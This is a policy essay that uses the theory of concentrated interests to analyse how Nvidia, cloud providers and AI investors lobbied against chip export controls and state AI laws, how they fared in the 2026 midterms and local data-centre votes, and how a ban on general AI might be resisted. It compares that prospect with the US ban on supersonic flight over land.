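By the spring of 2025 the H20 was the most advanced AI chip that American companies could legally sell to China, and people in the industry expected President Trump to restrict it. The White House dropped the plan after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a $1-million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). On 9 April, the day that report appeared, officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 after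 all.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for H20 chips and parts it could no longer use. It also failed to ship $2.5 billion of H20s before the quarter ended and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next, which would bring lost sales to $10.5 billion in less than four months. The company could bear this, since its revenue for the quarter was $44 billion, 69 per cent more than a year earlier.

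Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Within a week Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, which S&P Global described as a reversal of the April policy. Some lawmakers asked Trump to reconsider, but in August Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips it had just allowed them to sell to China. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The deal resembles a side payment, except that the recipient was the government itself, which now had a financial reason to let the sales continue.

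Nvidia had persuaded the US government to allow H20 sales to China, but few sales followed. Chinese regulators questioned the company about supposed security flaws in the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued the rule, under which it would consider licences case by case and limit a company's shipments to China to half of what it shipped to American customers. In eight months Nvidia had gone from losing permission to sell the H20 in China to gaining permission to sell the H200, and Congress had not voted on any of these changes.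 This fits the theory that concentrated interests win through licences and adjusted rules.

### The bill Congress dropped in 2025

Members of Congress who wanted stricter controls tried to put them in the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text is very likely to become law.

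In 2025 they backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. Supporters called it "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" to shortages at home, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Some large chip buyers also had a stake in the bill, and Microsoft and Anthropic supported it.

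The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill in October. Parameter, a financial news site, reported that White House officials then urged Congress to reject it. Meanwhile, some lawmakers worked on an alternative that would have restricted exports to China for 30 months. In early December congressional leaders left the act out of the final text. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". Trump announced the H200 decision five days after that article appeared.

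The theory predicts that a restriction should be safer when some firms profit from it. Such firms existed here, but the restriction still failed, probably because they had much less at stake than Nvidia. Microsoft would have liked a better place in the queue for chips, but it was already one of Nvidia's largest customers and could get by without the law.

### What the lobbying cost

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the effort to preserve chip sales to China cost nearly $10.5 million. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, has long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, and helped direct its lobbying.

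The published records account for only part of the total. Turner (2026), summarizing the CBS investigation in *Brian Mast*, reports that the association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history. Nvidia spent nearly $5 million and had 34 lobbyists, up from 4 in 2022. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found $4.97 million in Nvidia's own filings but could not trace the remaining $3.7 million of the CBS figure. The traceable money may also overstate lobbying on China, because companies report their lobbying on all subjects together.

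Even so, the timing suggests that much of Nvidia's lobbying spending was about chip exports. The company spent $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, when the fight over the GAIN AI Act was escalating, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying records. That is over a third of all the lobbying spending Nvidia had reported since 2015.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association's lobbying, 2025 | $1.8 million |
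| Nvidia's own lobbying, 2025 | $4.97 million |
| Whole effort, according to CBS News | Nearly $10.5 million |
| H20 sales Nvidia lost or expected to lose, April to July 2025 | $10.5 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue from China in the year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion |
| Nvidia's possible AI chip sales to China in a year | Up to $50 billion |

The last figure comes from *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, an article about the GAIN AI Act reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nvidia keeps roughly half its revenue as profit, so $50 billion of sales would earn it about $25 billion. A $10.5 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping those sales by 0.04 percentage points. The $50 billion is probably too high, because Chinese regulators might block the purchases and because, when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell some of China's share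 to other customers. But even if the sales at stake were only a tenth as large, the campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of keeping them by less than half a percentage point.

Nvidia therefore had good reason to pay alone, as Olson's theory predicts for the largest member of a group. It supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in the filings, while AMD stood to gain from the same licences. Even if other companies supplied all of the missing $3.7 million, Nvidia's share would be just under half, which is still a lot for one company in an industry.

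One possible reason Nvidia spent so little is that it had cheaper and better ways to influence the government. Its chief executive's meetings with the president do not show up as millions of dollars in lobbying reports, and neither does the government's share of revenue. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s, the government's 25 per cent would be $2.5 billion, well over two hundred times the CBS figure.

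### Access and arguments

Three people who knew of Teter's communications said he spoke several times a day to senior officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department grants the licences. Turner reports that former officials and colleagues called Teter a "bulldog" who "steamrolled" policymakers. The trade association honoured Lutnick at an event in March. A former official of the association said Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls. If so, Nvidia could also lobby Washington through a group that could claim to represent a whole industry.

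This kind of access works best when few people make the decision. Nvidia needed to convince a president and a commerce secretary, and as long as they agreed with it, opponents in Congress could stop them only by passing a law. A general AI ban run by a licensing agency would have the same weakness if the president could direct the agency or replace its head.

Nvidia mainly argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, whereas controls leave the market to Huawei, its largest Chinese competitor. In May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. The argument is partly right, because Chinese chipmakers gain customers when American ones have to leave. But at least until Chinese chips caught up, Nvidia's chips would give China's AI developers and armed forces more computing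 power, which the controls were meant to prevent. China's government has also discouraged purchases of the H20, which suggests that it intends to end the dependence anyway.

Nvidia attacked the GAIN AI Act as the work of left-wing "A.I. doomers", although Republicans had proposed it.

The industry also said that some rules might be impossible to carry out. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to track where advanced chips go, to make it harder for smugglers to divert them to China. In March 2026 the trade association opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report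 Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this account rests on Foster's word. However, Nvidia had announced software in December 2025 that could indicate which country a customer's chips were in.

Tracking chips would also matter for a ban on general AI, because an agency enforcing a cap on computation would have to know where the large collections of chips were. The agency would rely on chipmakers to tell it what tracking can do, since they know more about this than any regulator, but they would have a reason to exaggerate how hard tracking is.

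### The push before the scandal

The campaign for stricter limits revived well before November 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the 2027 defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

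By late September, Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). In late October, White House officials gave congressional staff their comments on the measures (The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*). In 2025, a similar sequence ended with Congress dropping the GAIN AI Act.

### What changed in November 2026

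In early November news organisations reported that Huang had a personal relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China's government. Beijing has denied that she is a spy. The reported relationship became a political matter because she had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Neither suspicion has been established as fact.

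Huang stepped down on 12 November. That day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties called for tougher rules. Some also criticised Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, and White House officials discussed whether he should leave his post. Within a couple of weeks the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

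The case against selling chips to China was much the same in November as in 2025, when Congress had let the sales go ahead, but more people were watching. A technical dispute over licences had become a story about spying that any voter could follow, and a politician who quietly removed the limits from the defence bill could expect to have to defend doing so. Scissors and Wong (2026) immediately made use of this attention in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, an example of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics.

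The scandal would probably have had much less effect without the work done beforehand. The bills already existed, the House had passed its defence bill, and Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three measures in line for inclusion. If the story had broken in February, after the defence bill had passed, supporters might have had to keep the public's attention for ten months. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may also have weakened Nvidia's position, though Republicans were among the strongest supporters of the limits.

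Nvidia kept its access to the president. Huang returned as chief executive eleven days after resigning, once Trump had vouched for him. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. He gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In the same report, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the defence bill to get the military spending he wanted.

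Nvidia also began to make concessions. On 30 November it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software. Three days later Huang told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill the year before and now said it supported it (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

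PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026) reports that Nvidia accepted undisclosed conditions from Chinese regulators to win their approval for an important deal. The report draws on Teter's testimony to Congress, which lawmakers released on 7 December. Lutnick still has to face the Senate's questions about Nvidia's chip sales to China, according to AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

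### Where the defence bill stands

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three chip bills join the defence bill. His was the last approval that the sponsors needed. Faisal describes what the three would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

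- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

- The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Negotiators softened it, so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could ask for permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

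The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the combined bill dated 8 December, would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies based in China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern. It would also cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume that goes to users in the United States, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to pass the final text and Trump had to sign it.

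The cap closely resembles the one in the Commerce Department's rule of January 2026. An administration can rewrite that rule on its own, but it needs Congress to remove a cap written into a statute. If the cap applies to each type of chip, permitted sales to China will shrink as American customers move on to newer models, even if the cap itself doesn't change.

The ban on Blackwell sales is weaker than it looks, because the law guarantees it for only 18 months. By the middle of 2028 most people will probably have forgotten the scandal, but Nvidia will still have its lobbyists. Blackwell will also be an old chip by then, so Nvidia can argue that selling it would give China little advantage. Congress's power to block other licences is also limited, because a sale would go ahead unless Congress acted within 30 days.

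Nvidia's investors have less to fear from the bill than the fight over it suggests. The company has stopped selling H200s to China under licence and tells investors to expect no revenue there, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips last quarter. Even in the quarter to January 2026, that would have been only 3.5 per cent of Nvidia's $68 billion total revenue.

### What chipmakers would lose under a ban on general AI

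A ban on general AI would cost Nvidia far more than losing the Chinese market. Data centres accounted for $194 billion of the company's $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026. Most of the rest came from chips for video games, cars and design work, which a ban would hardly affect.

Tool AI needs data centres too, so the ban would remove only part of the $194 billion. The size of that part depends on what customers use the chips for. Nvidia estimated in early 2024 that about 40 per cent of its data-centre revenue over the previous year came from running models, which leaves roughly 60 per cent for training them. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show a larger share for development. They put the company's spending on computing in 2024 at about $7 billion, with some $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for running models for users. Running models has probably become a larger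 share since then, because hundreds of millions more people use AI and agents that work for hours need far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question.

Training and running do not map neatly onto general AI and tool AI. Developers of tool AI also train models, and customers who run autonomous agents may be running general AI. Suppose that half of all chips go to training and half to running, and that a ban would end 60 per cent of the training and 20 per cent of the running. Chip use would fall by

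0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

Forty per cent of $194 billion is about $78 billion a year, more than four times what Nvidia earned in China in its last full year before the H20 restriction. The percentages are guesses. If the ban covered only the largest training runs and not agents, the loss could be a quarter of that.

But this calculation treats chips as if customers used them up each year. Chips last for several years, so Nvidia's sales depend heavily on how fast its customers are expanding. For example, customers might own 10 million AI chips, of which 2 million wear out each year, and buy 7 million new ones a year, mostly to grow. If a ban ended 40 per cent of the uses, tool AI would need only 6 million chips, leaving 4 million spare. Even if tool AI grew by 30 per cent in the following year, it would need 7.8 million chips, and customers would still have 8 million that worked, so they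 would not need to buy any. With the same growth in the second year, they would need about 10 million and have 6 million left, so they would buy about 4 million, still well below the 7 million a year they bought before the ban.

Real customers would buy some chips in the first year, because newer ones use less electricity for the same work. The example still shows why a chipmaker would fear a ban that its customers could tolerate. A cloud provider could move its idle chips to other uses, where they would compete with Nvidia's new ones. SK Hynix and Samsung would face the same problem with memory, and TSMC with the chips it makes for Nvidia.

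If tool AI grew as much as Aguirre expects, it might absorb the spare chips within a year or two, and chipmakers would start expanding again. This is quite possible, and it would weaken their opposition to a ban that had already lasted that long. It would do less to stop them from fighting a ban before it passed, when the surplus was still to come and the growth of tool AI was only a forecast.

Chipmakers would therefore probably fight a ban on general AI much harder than they have fought the export controls. If Nvidia spent a hundred times what it spent on lobbying in 2025, the total would be about $500 million, less than 1 per cent of the $78 billion in the example.

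Chipmakers would also have a better argument against a ban than they have against export limits. Many of the politicians who turned against Nvidia in November want to limit China's chips so that the United States builds the most powerful AI first. A ban on general AI would require them to give up that aim, or at least to trust China to give it up too. Unless China had agreed to a similar ban, Nvidia could argue that the ban would give China the lead, and some of its strongest opponents on exports might take its side.

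## Cloud providers, AI investors and the campaign against state AI laws

Nvidia gets its money when it ships a chip, but the buyer needs several years of use to earn back the price. If a ban on general AI passed during those years, the buyer would bear the loss. The largest buyers are cloud companies, and together with AI investors they have tried since 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI. State AI laws are far milder than a ban, but the campaign against them shows how these companies and investors try to remove a restriction, and how voters react when they notice.

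### What the cloud companies have spent and borrowed

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They raised their plans during the year:

| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
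| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies run ordinary computing services. But AI is the main reason for the increase.

Even companies this profitable are borrowing to pay for it. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and such financing makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. Lenders would therefore have a reason to oppose a ban. Amazon could repay its bonds from its other businesses,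 but a small company that owns only data centres might default. Pension funds and insurers hold a lot of corporate debt, so the industry could argue, with some justification, that a ban would hurt ordinary savers.

### Why finished data centres make their owners fight harder

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build. It then brings in $3.5 billion a year for five years and costs $0.5 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, it earns $15 billion over its life after running costs. Call this R, and call the construction cost K. If a ban passes before construction starts, the company keeps its $10 billion and loses only the profit it expected:

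R − K = $5 billion.

If the ban passes the day after the data centre opens, the $10 billion is already gone. The company loses everything the data centre would have earned, except for S, the amount the machines can still earn from uses that remain legal:

R − S.

If S is zero, the loss is $15 billion, three times what it would have been before construction. Each new data centre would therefore increase resistance to a ban, and the four companies are building them faster than ever.

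S depends on how much of the capacity tool AI could use, which nobody knows. Under the guesses used earlier for Nvidia, a ban would end 40 per cent of chip use, leaving tool AI to use the other 60 per cent of the machines. Owners would cut their prices to find customers for the rest, and lower prices would attract new uses. If prices fell by 40 per cent and tool AI took up all the spare capacity, the data centre would bring in $2.1 billion a year, S would be $8 billion, and the owner would still lose $7 billion.

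This resistance should fade as the machines age. Three years after opening, only $6 billion of the $15 billion is still to come, and after five years the owner has nothing left to lose on that equipment. Cloud companies would probably fight hardest just before a ban passed and for a year or two afterwards. Ten years into the ban, they would own equipment bought for tool AI.

Shareholders in AI developers would stay interested in repeal for longer. A share in OpenAI is largely a bet on products that nobody has built yet, and unlike a chip, it does not wear out. If the company survived by selling tool AI, its shareholders could keep hoping for repeal indefinitely.

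### The attempt to bar state AI laws for ten years

By 2025 states had passed dozens of AI laws, on matters such as faked images, discrimination by algorithms and the protection of artists. None of these laws threatened to leave data centres idle, and the companies mainly objected to having to follow different rules in different states.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax bill with a clause that would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The clause was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). AppleInsider, citing the Financial Times, reported that the trade association INCOMPAS was lobbying for it on behalf of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported it. Most companies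 let these associations argue for it publicly, which spared them from defending an unpopular measure under their own names.

The tax bill suited them because Senate rules for budget bills let Republicans pass it without any Democratic votes. To help fit the clause into a budget bill, Senator Ted Cruz tied it to federal money for rural broadband, which states could lose if they kept regulating AI. At first this was what Wilson called client politics, and few people noticed the clause. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill, then admitted she had not known about the clause and said she would otherwise have voted no.

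Opponents organised within weeks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Teamsters union, several consumer groups and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called the clause "far too blunt an instrument". The conservative Heritage Foundation and officials in all 50 states also criticised it.

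This speed fits Olson's account of lobbying as a by-product, since most of these organisations already existed for other purposes. The Teamsters collect dues to bargain over wages, and state legislators had offices, staff and a strong interest in keeping their powers. Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from unauthorised use of AI, which Nashville's music industry had a concentrated interest in keeping. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, promised to strip the clause from the bill.

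Republicans needed all but three of their senators, and at least four had doubts. Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Only Thom Tillis, who had complained that there could be 50 different legal frameworks, voted to keep it.

The clause had more support among senators than the margin suggests. Cruz and others who had wanted it voted to remove it once it was going to fail. It might have become law if two or three of the doubters had given way, but almost none of its supporters wanted to be on record defending it.

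### The attempts that followed

Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology companies, had warned before the vote, "Don't expect it to disappear." In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. Around the same week, Congress also dropped from the bill the GAIN AI Act, the limit on chip exports that Nvidia opposed. In these cases the industry got its way only where it needed Congress to do nothing, which suggests that the default outcome mattered at least as much as money.

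Trump then acted without Congress in December 2025, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but a state that expects a lawsuit and the loss of federal money may pass a weaker law or none. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national law that would override many state ones.

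*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that a single national framework was still the main aim of the industry's election spending that summer. Congress had passed no such law by the November elections, and after a year and a half of campaigning the industry faced stricter state laws than when it began. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will require the same when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

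If Congress lifted a national ban on general AI, California or New York might pass its own, and many developers would find it hard to avoid both states. Companies that wanted to build general AI would then also need a federal law that overrides state bans.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The industry also tried to change who sits in Congress. In the United States, groups called super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general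 election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition may have little effect, because a gift for policy work can free other donations for campaigning. Anthropic's reasons for supporting regulation may be partly commercial, as its critics say, but it is acting as the kind of patron that citizen groups usually need.

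Two donors supplied the equivalent of half of Leading the Future's starting money, which fits Olson's prediction that the group members with the largest stakes will pay for the others. But the cloud companies have far more invested in AI than Andreessen and Horowitz do, and Stan does not list them among the biggest donors. Perhaps they preferred to let others pay. They also had less reason to pay than the size of their data centres suggests, and much less than a ban would give them, because a state law on safety reports does not stop anyone from renting out computers.

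### Where the $79 million went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, a total that includes both sides.

| Spending in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Both networks, on primaries | $50.7 million |
| Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million |
| Public First, for Bores | About $15 million |
| Leading the Future, on the general election | About $10 million |
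| Leading the Future's money left afterwards | Just over $20 million |

Well over a quarter of the $79 million went into the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent money to defeat Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. (Sledge puts the two sides' total at $21.3 million, slightly less than Stan's figures imply.) Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

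Both networks then became more cautious. By Sledge's count, they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. That alone is about 6 per cent of the $79 million, so some of it may have been spent in the last few days before the election, or the two counts may define a contested race differently. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

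Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November. About two-thirds of their money came from the crypto industry, so the result is weaker evidence about AI money than it seems. Sam Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

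### Forty of 41 votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states also decided local measures about data centres. They went against the industry in 40 of 41, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, an analysis for the elections encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The measures asked for quite different things:

| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
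| Approved a full ban on data centres | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centres | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Refused rezoning or another step towards a data centre | 6 |
| Rejected extra reviews of large developments | 1 |

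The count adds up, but fewer than half of the measures banned or paused construction, and nine only expressed an opinion. Other trackers define the category differently. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Redbud Consulting, which counted 45 measures and also found a single exception.

That exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where residents voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews. The mayor said the measure also covered other businesses and "would have been financially burdensome to a city our size" (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure's supporters blamed a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

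By mid-November the industry had lost 46 of 47 votes, a count that includes six earlier ones (McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). It then won two more, which brought its record to 46 losses in 49 votes. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let the town issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt (2026), *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Builders had already started work in both Clarksville and Harwood. Perhaps people object less to a data centre once they can no longer prevent it and can expect some tax revenue from it, though two towns are too few to establish this.

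Places where people were already angry were more likely to hold a vote, so these towns were not a random sample of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and citizens had started more than half of the initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). But the anger extended beyond these towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

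The results are consistent with Olson's theory, even though ordinary residents beat some of the world's richest companies, because the residents of a small town are a small group. A family living next to a data centre may lose sleep and part of the value of its house, a far larger loss than the $300 a year in the invented example. Opponents in Clarksville needed only 425 signatures to force a vote on each bond measure, so each person who helped made a noticeable difference. The companies had less at stake in any one town because they could build in another.

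Companies could not avoid a national ban on general AI by moving elsewhere in the country, and the ban's defenders would be spread across the continent and would not know each other. People who live near data centres might not join them, because most complain about electricity bills, water and noise, which are the same whether the computers run general AI or tool AI.

### Why the money bought so little

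Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish its opponents and reward its allies. Few voters had strong feelings about crypto regulation then, so candidates risked few votes by siding with the industry. AI was different by the autumn of 2026, when the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. An AI company's support could now lose a candidate votes, and the more openly the company spent, the more easily opponents could point this out.

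According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats win several important races. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites a national poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. But people readily tell pollsters that an issue matters to them, and Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats won by so much that many of the Republicans the networks supported would probably have lost anyway, so their losses are weak evidence that AI money backfired.

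The two networks also spent against each other in the fight over Bores, with $15 million coming from one part of the AI industry and $8 million from another. A ban on general AI would remove much of this division, because Anthropic also wants to build general AI. Public First's donors might then stop giving or support the other side.

### What the money may still buy

Results in close races may not show whether the donors got what they wanted. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could hardly affect the result. White (2026) writes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto super PACs do this deliberately, as a "back the winners" strategy that rewards loyalty and inflates their success rates. If AI donors had the same purpose, they were paying for the goodwill of people who were certain to be in Congress in 2027, when it may again consider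 overriding state AI laws. That goodwill would be most useful on a technical amendment that voters were not following.

The defeat of Bores may also discourage other legislators from writing strict AI laws, because they now know that doing so could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Bores also attracted $15 million of support, which should reassure them a little, but an ambitious politician might still prefer to avoid the fight. If some laws go unwritten for this reason, the spending will have had an effect that election results don't show.

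Like Nvidia, the four cloud companies could spend far more on politics if a ban threatened them. Their planned capital spending for 2026 is about $83 million an hour, which is more than all the AI super PACs spent on Congress in the whole election. The companies might waste much of their political money while voters are as hostile as they were in November. It would have more effect in a year when most people had stopped thinking about AI.

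## Companies not yet in the market and the ban on supersonic flight over land

Nvidia, the cloud companies and the venture capitalists behind Leading the Future were already rich when they began lobbying over AI. A ban on general AI would also shut out companies with hardly any revenue, including some not yet founded. The United States has had a similar ban since 1973, when it prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. For decades almost nobody lobbied to end it. The government now proposes to repeal it, and a start-up called Boom Supersonic played a large part in that change.

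### Why the government banned the speed and not just the noise

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that merge on the way down and reach the ground as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so an airliner crossing the country would disturb people along a strip about 50 miles wide.

In 1964 the government tested whether people would get used to sonic booms. Military jets made about 1,250 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed at the end said they could not learn to live with the booms, and thousands complained, many of them about cracked plaster and broken windows. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which campaigned against the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing with government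 money. Congress cut off the money in 1971.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, imposed the ban two years later. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposal to repeal the ban, researchers could not say how strong a boom people would accept, and nobody could reliably control booms, so the agency prohibited supersonic flight itself. It said at the time that it objected only to the booms, and that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might one day be possible. Companies could apply for special permission to break the sound barrier in tests. The ban had no expiry date, so anyone who wanted to end it had to persuade the government to act.

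### Decades with few opponents

Boeing was the obvious company to fight the ban, but it had lost its supersonic project before the ban began, and it made good money from slower aircraft. Britain and France had built a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but they fought mainly for permission to land it at Washington and New York. They won, and Concorde flew across the Atlantic until 2003. Passengers who would have liked a faster flight to Los Angeles were a diffuse interest, and probably few of them thought about the ban.

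The record of special permissions shows how little was going on. The FAA has issued only four, and it issued the first in 2003, thirty years after the ban:

| Year | Recipient | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Scaled Composites | SpaceShipOne, a spaceplane |
| 2010 | Gulfstream | A business jet |
| 2024 | Boom Supersonic | XB-1, a small test aircraft for a future airliner |
| 2026 | Hermeus | An uncrewed aircraft |

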